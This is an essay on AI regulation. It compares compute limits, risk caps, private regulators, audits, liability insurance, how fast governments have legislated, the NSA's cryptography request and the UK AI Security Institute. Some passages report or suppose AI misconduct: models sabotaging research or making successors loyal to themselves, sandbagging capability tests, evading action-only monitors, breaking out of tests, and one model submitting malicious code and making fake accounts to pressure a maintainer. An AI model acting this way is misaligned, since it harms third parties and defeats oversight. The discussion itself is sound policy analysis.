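The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, and to leave idle any computers they couldn't use for this. An auditor would check that the customers were real and that nobody was training a new model. A company could partly get round the pause by having its current models produce training data for later,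 and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run them. Officials would have little room for favouritism, because the rule is the same for everyone and a breach is fairly obvious, but they could still lift the pause at the wrong time.

A less drastic option would set minimum shares for how companies use their computing power. For example, each company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. An auditor would again check the customers. A company might still pay a friendly firm to generate training data with its models and send the data back, which would look like an ordinary sale. To prevent this, the project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data produced by their customers' use.

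The 25% for safety is harder to police, because a lot of research makes a model both safer and more capable. The project proposes that auditors mostly check whether the company has published its code and results, instead of trying to separate safety research from capabilities research. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would be paying for research that all its competitors could use. This is clever, because officials are bad at judging what research is for but can check whether it was published.

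The proposal has drawbacks, though. Companies might keep their best unpublished methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and those may be the methods that most need study. If auditors let companies keep some details secret, they could be generous to one company and strict with another. The project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it only if the published work was mainly about safety. Officials would also need to measure how fast models were improving to adjust the shares, and a company might train its models to do badly on those tests.

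Instead of setting shares, the government could let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still build and sell new models, but they couldn't immediately use them to build the next ones. At the four-month doubling rate, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model can. The rule would therefore delay the point at which a misaligned model used in research is capable enough to sabotage it or make its successor loyal to itself. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will hardly slow anyone down.

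To enforce the nine-month rule, auditors would have to look at what the newest models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company could describe research as testing or monitoring, so the project would drop any exceptions for that work if they proved too easy to exploit. The rule also gives officials more room for abuse than fixed shares do. For example, they might have to decide whether a new model is doing AI research when it repairs the software that schedules training runs, and they could decide differently for a friend and an enemy.

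The most ambitious option is to cap the risk each company may create. Several outside organisations would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming months would cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI systems permanently taking power from humanity. The government would average their estimates and forbid any company from exceeding a limit, perhaps 1% a month. To stay below the limit, a company would need a convincing safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

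A limit of 1% a month is alarmingly high. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. Over 30 months, the chance would be about 60%, so the monthly limit would have to fall as development slowed. The project chose the figure because it thinks the US could do little better on its own. Its example assumes a 75% chance of an AI takeover if development continued at full speed, which a good risk cap might reduce to around 40%.

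A company could hide bad results from the assessors, but it would probably do better by pressing them for a lower estimate. Officials could press them too, and it would be very hard to prove that an assessor had put a company's risk at 1.2% instead of 0.8% to please a minister.

### Simple limits or better aim

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk cap would be best if a government could run it well. Fixed shares of computing power gain most of their extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Fixed shares also stay the same whatever a company discovers. If engineers caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, they ought to stop using the model until they understood the problem, but a company that stayed within its shares could go on using it. Under a risk cap,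 the assessors would raise their risk estimate and the company would have to act. The cap would also reward a company for choosing a safer method, even one that needed ten times as much computing power.

But all this depends on good judgement and honest officials. A limit on computing power slows every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but investigators could check computer records against a clear rule. In the penalty game in the previous section, a regulator's accuracy mattered more than its speed. Simple limits improve accuracy by giving the regulator something easier to measure, although this measure is only loosely related to danger.

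The project would start with the simple limits and move towards a risk cap as officials and assessors gained experience. That seems sensible, but they might not have long to learn, since the project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. A risk cap also needs assessors who can quantify the danger. METR has assessed risks at several AI companies, but its report gave no probabilities.

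### Letting private regulators compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) would let developers choose their assessors, whereas under a risk cap the government would choose them. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. They think governments can't write technical rules fast enough, but that companies shouldn't decide for themselves how much risk the public takes. They propose that governments set the required outcome and that licensed private regulators compete to find ways of achieving it.

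They illustrate this with the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed testing firm.
2. It appoints a group of experts to judge the firms against a broad outcome, such as high confidence that attackers can't use a model to make certain toxins.
3. Firms apply for licences and show the experts how they would achieve this.
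4. Each developer chooses a firm and pays it. The firm tries to break through the model's safeguards and can require changes.
5. The experts keep checking the firms' work, and suspend or revoke the licence of any that falls short.

The law would specify only the outcome, so it wouldn't tie developers to an outdated technical method. Private regulators could also pay much higher salaries than a government agency, and investors might fund them to develop new tests. But officials would still have to notice when a private regulator was doing a bad job.

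Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. All the regulators would have to achieve the same outcome, so in theory they would compete only on price and convenience, but a regulator could still profit from leniency if the government was unlikely to catch it. Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to a regulator, and going easy on developers would bring in another $20 million of business. Leniency would then be profitable unless the government had more than a one-in-five chance of noticing it and revoking the licence.

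For some technologies, officials could probably judge regulators by their results. If the cars under one regulator crash twice as often as the others, officials will soon see it in the accident figures. With misaligned AI, even one catastrophe may be too many. Suppose a strict regulator's clients run a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year and a lenient regulator's clients run 2%. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 98% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has an 82% chance. Officials who waited for results would learn almost nothing, so they would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise that governments lack.

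Hadfield and Clark acknowledge most of these problems. They point to the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis and were not liable for mistaken ratings. They also accept that governments would need technical staff, and that competition among regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. This is a serious limitation for frontier models, which only a few companies develop. The small number of developers also weakens one attraction of the scheme, that officials could oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the start-ups that regulate them.

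Governments could stop developers from shopping for lenient assessors by not letting them choose who assesses them. Under the AI Futures Project's risk cap, the same assessors would judge every company, and their opinions would carry the same weight each time. But officials would then choose the assessors, which would give a malicious government more power.

### Independent verification organisations

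American legislators have begun to adopt a milder version of this idea, the independent verification organisation. This is a private body that a government approves to check a developer's safety work. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulators, it usually can't set rules or impose fines. Illinois was the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These auditors do a similar job but don't need government approval. The table compares the Illinois law with California's and with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. Under the federal bill, verification organisations would be licensed by CAISSI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models (called CAISI until 2026).

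| | Must developers take part? | What does the outsider check? | Who approves the outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, law | Yes, every year | Whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety plan | The developer chooses, subject to rules on independence and experience |
| California, law | No | The risks of an AI system and how to measure them | A state agency, which has until 2028 to set the criteria |
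| Great American AI Act, draft | Yes, twice a year | Compliance with the law, and whether the developer's safety plan is adequate | CAISSI |

Other states have gone less far. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for independent verification. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot.

An Illinois developer with a weak safety plan could pass its audit by following that plan. The federal draft would require outside reviewers to judge the plan itself, which is more useful but leaves more room for argument and for pressure from the developer that hires them.

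California's law began as a bill much more generous to developers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the original bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a developer certified by an approved private body would have had a complete defence against most lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bodies applying for approval would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general couldn't have changed their plans. Fathom sponsored the bill and counted itself among the handful of organisations qualified to issue certificates.

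That version would have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier, because the easiest certificate to get would have protected them as well as the hardest. Victims would have borne the consequences of the weaker checks. The committee warned in its analysis that immunity discourages people from taking care, and legislators later removed the immunity. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. A court can therefore consider how thorough the audit was, which makes a lenient audit less useful to a developer.

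The final law also forbids verifiers from accepting payment that depends on the result, but a verifier that writes a harsh report may still lose the client the following year.

Trade associations opposed the California bill partly because they doubted the quality of the verifiers. BSA, which represents software companies, thought the bill had inadequate safeguards for the verifiers' competence and credibility. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter on a companion bill in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". These groups would prefer less regulation, but their concern is reasonable. Independent verification spares officials from inspecting every model themselves, but it still requires good inspectors and someone in government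 who can recognise them.

### Liability with insurance

Insurers are another kind of private regulator, but a careless insurer loses its own money. Bullock (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to make AI companies bear the cost of the risks they create through three changes to the law. Strict liability would make a developer pay for certain harms even if nobody could prove it had been careless. Punitive damages would let courts charge a developer more than the victim lost. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

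Compulsory insurance could give a developer a financial reason to improve safety before anything went wrong. Suppose a developer must carry $50 billion of cover, and its insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The insurer will charge at least $500 million a year. If better containment would halve the risk, it could save the developer about $250 million a year. A developer could still shop for the insurer that asked the fewest questions, but an insurer that charged too little would expect to lose money, whereas an auditor gets its fee even if it underestimates the risk.

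Liability insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough for insurers to estimate. In a very large disaster it has the same weakness as ordinary lawsuits, because the premium doesn't reflect damage above the amount of cover. Punitive damages could partly make up for this. If an AI system escaped a developer's control and did only minor damage, a court could make the developer pay damages for the catastrophe it had narrowly avoided, though the court would have to guess how likely that catastrophe had been.

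Liability avoids the slow process of writing technical rules, and a president would find it harder to direct thousands of lawsuits than one agency. Politics would still matter, because legislators would have to decide how much insurance to require and which harms strict liability covers. Developers would have strong reasons to lobby for less insurance and fewer harms, and few members of the public would notice, as in Olson's theory.

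### How much power officials need

In *A simple model of AI governance*, published on Marginal Revolution in March 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government, whoever is in power. But he expects a federal government that feels it has no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants permanent government interference that does something for safety and gives officials some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much.

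Cowen's post is a few sentences long and gives no evidence for the prediction. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) provides some, describing a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in which the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for wartime emergencies and foreign adversaries to punish the company. At the time, frontier AI development in the US was almost entirely unregulated. That fits Cowen's model, but a government with more routine control over AI might have used that control against Anthropic too. Giving officials the feeling of control is also dangerous, because a minister who receives a reassuring audit every year may not ask whether anyone could stop a dangerous model.

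Winter and Bullock are more hopeful about what officials could do with preparation. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to build the ability to regulate before deciding how much to regulate. They argue that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that governments will inevitably oversee a technology with major military uses. Competent institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until it needs them will probably act clumsily.

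Winter and Bullock would therefore spend almost unlimited public money on preparation while placing very few burdens on companies. Governments would hire more experts, test models, help companies protect their secrets, require safety reports and protect whistleblowers. Reporting need not be onerous, since an abandoned federal rule would have required only about five companies to email the government once every few months. They would also let an agency define which models the rules cover, because Congress and state legislatures are slow to correct a bad definition. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage and veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

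Winter and Bullock don't propose expanding emergency powers because they take seriously the objection that officials with a new power will look for reasons to use it. They also say most of their measures would do more to help a government protect people than to help it threaten them. This is convincing for whistleblower protection but less convincing for the experts, who would work for whichever government was in power. A reader of Bullock's shorter article pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, and thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there.

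Private regulation wouldn't remove the need for competent officials. Winter and Bullock note that Hadfield and Clark's scheme depends on a skilled and well-funded government office to license the private regulators and remove the bad ones. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could impose some kind of slowdown now with essentially no preparation. These views are compatible because only the more precise measures need much preparation.

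IFP, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, tried to identify preparations that governments would be unlikely to regret. Its 2026 report on the Pacing the Frontier statement concentrates on the risks of automated AI research. It proposes five criteria for policies in the near term:

- They should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
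- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
- They should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP makes 23 recommendations on this basis. It wants Congress to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year, and to require developers to report incidents and publish how they manage the risks of automated research. Several other recommendations concern technology for checking how a company or country uses its computers. For example, a device might measure a data centre's power consumption and infer whether it was training a model, without revealing anything else. If such devices worked, people could rely less on the honesty of companies and officials. But IFP reports that barely 50 people in the world are working on the problem.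 It suggests a competition in which teams receive real computers, sign mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated.

One of IFP's recommendations may conflict with the fifth criterion. It would let CAISSI place staff inside AI companies and also give those companies contracts for safety work. The staff would learn a great deal, but an agency that depends on companies for access and pays them for research could easily become too friendly with them.

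Another reader of Bullock's article thought the harder problem would come later, when a government had to decide whether to use the powers it had prepared. IFP suggests agreeing on thresholds in advance. If a company's automated research crossed one, the government would encourage the company to move computing power and staff to safety research or to serving customers. Officials who choose a threshold before they know which company will cross it first have less opportunity to favour anyone. They may also find it easier to act in a crisis if they have already decided what counts as one. However, IFP does not ask the government or the companies to commit to any particular guidelines, so officials would still have to decide whether to act when a company crossed a threshold.

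## How quickly governments have acted on AI

Several governments have made AI rules since the 28-month timetable was offered as an illustration. How long they took is a better test of whether the state is too slow to help.

How quickly a government has acted depends on when you start counting, so the table shows two intervals. One starts with the government's first proposal or major hearing, and the other starts on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and politicians almost everywhere began to take notice of general-purpose AI.

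| Measure | Starting point | In force | Months from starting point | Months from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 8 |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 37 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 49 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| EU AI Act, Commission's power to enforce those duties | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
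| EU AI Act, first duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
| Frontier safety law in the US Congress | May 2023 | Not passed | 42 so far | 48 so far |

The EU took more than twice as long as California to go from its first proposal to imposing duties on AI developers, but it looks slower partly because it started earlier. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the EU was five months faster, although nobody could fine a company for breaking the EU's duties until a year after they took effect.

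### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The legislative process took 39 of the 63 months between proposal and enforcement. The other 24 were waiting periods that legislators wrote into the Act to give companies time to prepare and the Commission time to hire staff. The Commission hired few people, and days before its enforcement powers began, the unit that would evaluate models had a staff of 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

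The 2021 draft had not anticipated general-purpose models, but adding them delayed the law less than one might expect. The European Parliament voted for duties on them in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. Negotiators still reached a deal on 8 December, less than six months after the Parliament's vote. Adding a subject to a law already halfway through is probably easier than starting a new one.

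AI changed greatly over these 63 months. If the length of tasks that AI could handle doubled every seven months, as METR estimates for 2019 to 2025, that length grew about 500-fold. The real figure is probably higher, because growth has sped up. When the Commission published its proposal, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which people mainly used to continue a piece of text. By the time the Commission could fine anyone, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

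The Act was originally about AI in high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, but the duties for those uses take effect even later. The EU took 39 months to create them, and they were due to begin in August 2026. The European standards bodies, however, were behind with the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the amendment took effect eight months later, in late July 2026, just before the deadline. Most of the high-risk duties now begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery begin in August 2028.

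The postponement is some evidence for the sceptics' view that officials write rules before anyone knows how to meet them. It also shows that the EU can correct a law fairly quickly when companies and governments both want it to.

### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has used its new powers much faster than it acquired them. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in the summer of 2026, around the time the powers began. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office some documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the first requests on 9 October, about ten weeks after the powers began.

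On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that these could open in December or slip to January, and that a company at fault could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. On that schedule, the investigations would open about six months after the incidents, and any fine would come later.

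The Commission may not have the power it needs, though. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers told reporters that the exemption covers such testing, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption made sense in 2021, when a company could test a language model without much danger to anyone outside the company. If the lawyers are right, the EU spent five years building a law that doesn't cover the first serious incidents of the kind people now worry about most. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the Act powerful enough because it threatens companies with huge fines or even bans, but those penalties wouldn't apply to exempt conduct.

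### Congress since 2023

The US Congress took up the issue at about the time of the EU's final negotiations but has not passed a law on frontier safety. In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led the hearing at which OpenAI's Sam Altman testified. That September they proposed having an independent body license companies that develop advanced models. Two years later they introduced a bill that would instead have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate risks such as loss of control.

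In September 2026, three years after the 2023 hearing, they were still asking for a vote. Their letter to congressional leaders said that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), it would require large developers to publish frameworks that explain whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates.

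In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but they hadn't released it by mid-September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was helping with the bill and hoped his committee could consider AI legislation, but wasn't sure the parties could agree. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wasn't part of the negotiations. She wants strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so Republicans could not pass one without Democrats.

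Lawmakers were also running out of time, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess until after the November midterm elections. Senator John Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control, but any one senator can block this shortcut. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them. By the end of September, News From The States predicted in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress would pass at most a fairly toothless measure on AI's electricity costs before the election.

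A new Congress meets in January 2027, and some of its members want much stricter rules. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that a bill could be vetoed by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance to pass something modest, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants a licensing system.

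### Slow, or unable to agree?

Procedure explains only part of this record. US politicians also disagree about whether to regulate AI, and faster rulemaking wouldn't settle that. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies could police themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, but that the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to act immediately. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) concludes that members are short of time but also disagree about whether regulating AI is their job at all.

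What Congress does once enough members agree helps show whether it is slow or just divided. Solender notes that crises sometimes bring the parties together, as in 2022, when Congress passed the first major gun safety law in decades. President Biden signed it 32 days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Congress has also passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI. It took only 11 months from introduction to signature because hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend the images.

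The distinction matters because slowness and disagreement have different remedies. If a government is slow, it can hire more experts, let an agency update the details or pass emergency powers in advance. If its members disagree, somebody has to persuade them or win an election. A crisis might also change their minds, but waiting for one would be a bad plan.

It also affects how we should judge the delay. Dickinson and Frazier, who advise legislators to wait, might count some of those 42 months as a success. If Johnson is right about China, refusing a moratorium was sensible, and Congress did it promptly. People who think the danger is urgent can fairly reply that a deadlocked legislature protects nobody, however fast it could move in theory. Rules such as the 60-vote threshold also make the two problems hard to separate completely, because they let a minority delay bills it disagrees with.

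### California and New York

The states have moved faster than Congress, though California needed two attempts. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

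Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it came into force on 1 January 2026. The 23 months in the table include both attempts, while SB 53 alone took 12. Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They can largely decide what the plan requires, so much of California's speed came from requiring less of them.

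During those 23 months, leading models went from answering almost immediately to reasoning at length and carrying out long tasks as agents. These changes made SB 53 less outdated than they might have made a more detailed law, because duties such as incident reporting stay relevant for longer.

New York's legislature was quicker still, passing the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after members introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after winning changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. Its main duties begin in January 2027, 22 months after the bill was introduced. Most of the time after the legislature's vote went to bargaining with the governor and giving companies time to prepare.

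State laws are also vulnerable to federal legislation. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its three-year override could displace much of what California and New York have done.

### China's four months

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It took public comments for a month and issued the final version with six other government bodies in July. The rules took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft and eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. AI didn't change much between April and August, so the rules fitted the chatbots that companies were building.

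The regulator could move this fast because it already controlled online content, had made rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for deepfakes at the start of 2023, and had companies registering their algorithms with it. It also didn't have to persuade a legislature, and no opposition party or independent court could delay it.

The regulator still softened the draft. The April version required all model output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempts models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. The regulator called the rules "interim", so it probably expected to revise them.

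China's rules are a counterexample to the claim that governments can't keep up, but they are of limited use for alignment. They mainly govern what chatbots tell the public. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their output has to respect "core socialist values". A system that behaves perfectly in conversation might still break out of a test environment, and because of the exemption, the rules would not apply to a company's internal tests. The EU's rules, which took more than five years to produce, have much the same gap.

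### A request to stop breaking codes

The US government has also acted quickly without making a rule. Encryption protects bank accounts and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that computers can't solve in a reasonable time. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model, neither of which affected systems in use. One seriously weakened a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher.

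VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. They also told the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it.

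On 3 December the New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes these reports.

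In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

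So the companies publicly accepted the need for secrecy but not the need to stop. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. The interval can't be calculated exactly because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries. If the private conversations began in the summer, the government responded within a few months, and perhaps within weeks, which is far less time than any statute in the table took.

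But the public part of the response was messy. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of confusing announcements:

- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had discovered a way, in theory, to attack newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside experts judged the attack impractical.
- On Wednesday, the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, and eight large technology companies backed the call.
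- The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".
- On Saturday, the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm people down.

In between, Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and even experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. This disruption seems tolerable if the warning makes banks and hospitals upgrade in time. VandeHei thought the government's approach was smart and proactive.

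It was also an unusually favourable case. Code-breaking is one of the few subjects on which a government may know as much as the leading AI companies, and VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle such a crisis. The US standards agency had also already published encryption standards that don't share these weaknesses, so officials had a remedy ready, whereas no equivalent exists for alignment.

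### The price of speed

Governments acted fastest when they asked for something narrow and didn't have to decide whether a model was aligned. The NSA's reported request covered one line of research at two companies, and China's regulator set rules for chatbots and similar services for the public. California's law applies to a handful of large developers and lets them decide most of what goes into their safety plans.

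Existing powers also helped governments act quickly. China's regulator built on its registry of algorithms, and the US had used export controls earlier in 2026 to make Anthropic suspend two models. In September Trump boasted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Such power makes informal requests more persuasive, because a company that refuses one from the NSA has to worry about its export licences and government contracts, even if no official mentions them.

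However, powers created for other purposes may fit AI badly, and informal pressure is hard for outsiders to check. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, an arrangement that resembles a secret regulatory regime. Even if every decision was good, a company can't easily appeal against a private request, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a dangerous model or punished a firm they disliked. Such discretion worries people who think governments have the wrong incentives.

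Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to learn from each other's failures. If officials withdraw a model because it deceived its testers, other developers should hear about it before they train something similar. Under a secret system, only the company and a few officials would know, and those officials may be gone after the next election. Secrecy is probably justified for findings about how to break encryption, since publishing them could help criminals, but there is less reason to hide most findings about misalignment.

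Some legislators want to replace the informal system with a public one. Trahan argues that the FRONTIER Act would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where people could see it, instead of leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus". Hawley is glad that the administration is testing some models informally, but wants a proper process, which would require a vote in Congress, to ensure that the testing continues.

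## Whether a government body can judge AI safety well and independently

Passing laws faster wouldn't help much if the officials applying them couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced a body to test advanced AI. Both began as small units inside a ministry and relied on companies to hand over their models voluntarily. Three years later the British body is still publishing its findings, while the American one has no permanent director and has stopped releasing its reports.

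### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It opened as the AI Safety Institute later that year, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, where several leading developers agreed that governments could test new models before release. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on serious threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or free speech. It continued to study how people might lose control of AI.

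The British institute has far more money than its American counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the American unit is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. That implies roughly $80 million for the British institute, in a country with about a fifth of the US population.

Some of this money has paid for specialists from the companies that the institute tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, at OpenAI. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and was advertising salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service, though a frontier developer might pay several times as much. These hires are fairly strong evidence that governments can attract AI experts. But somebody who hopes to return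 to a company may be reluctant to embarrass it.

The institute has also found things that developers had not published themselves:

- Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared how well different models resist misuse. Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but one model took them about ten minutes and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. A developer can measure its own safeguards, but it has little reason to publish a comparison in which it might do badly.
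- In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.
- In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated environments, the models more often slipped past a monitor that could see only their actions.

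The last finding is the most directly relevant to alignment, because developers rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The finding is also inconvenient for developers, and a body that simply served the industry would probably have been slower to publish it.

Even so, the institute isn't fully independent of the companies. They don't have to give it access, and a company that disliked its reports could cooperate less. Its first results, published in May 2024, didn't name the models it had tested. Ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. On the day they renamed the institute, they announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

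### When the tester causes the incident

During a cybersecurity test that UK AISI ran in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and was running it without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute said no harm resulted.

Testers need to switch safeguards off to find out what a model could do if those safeguards failed. But this makes the test more dangerous than ordinary use, and a government that requires more tests will create more chances for accidents. Private testers have done no better. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

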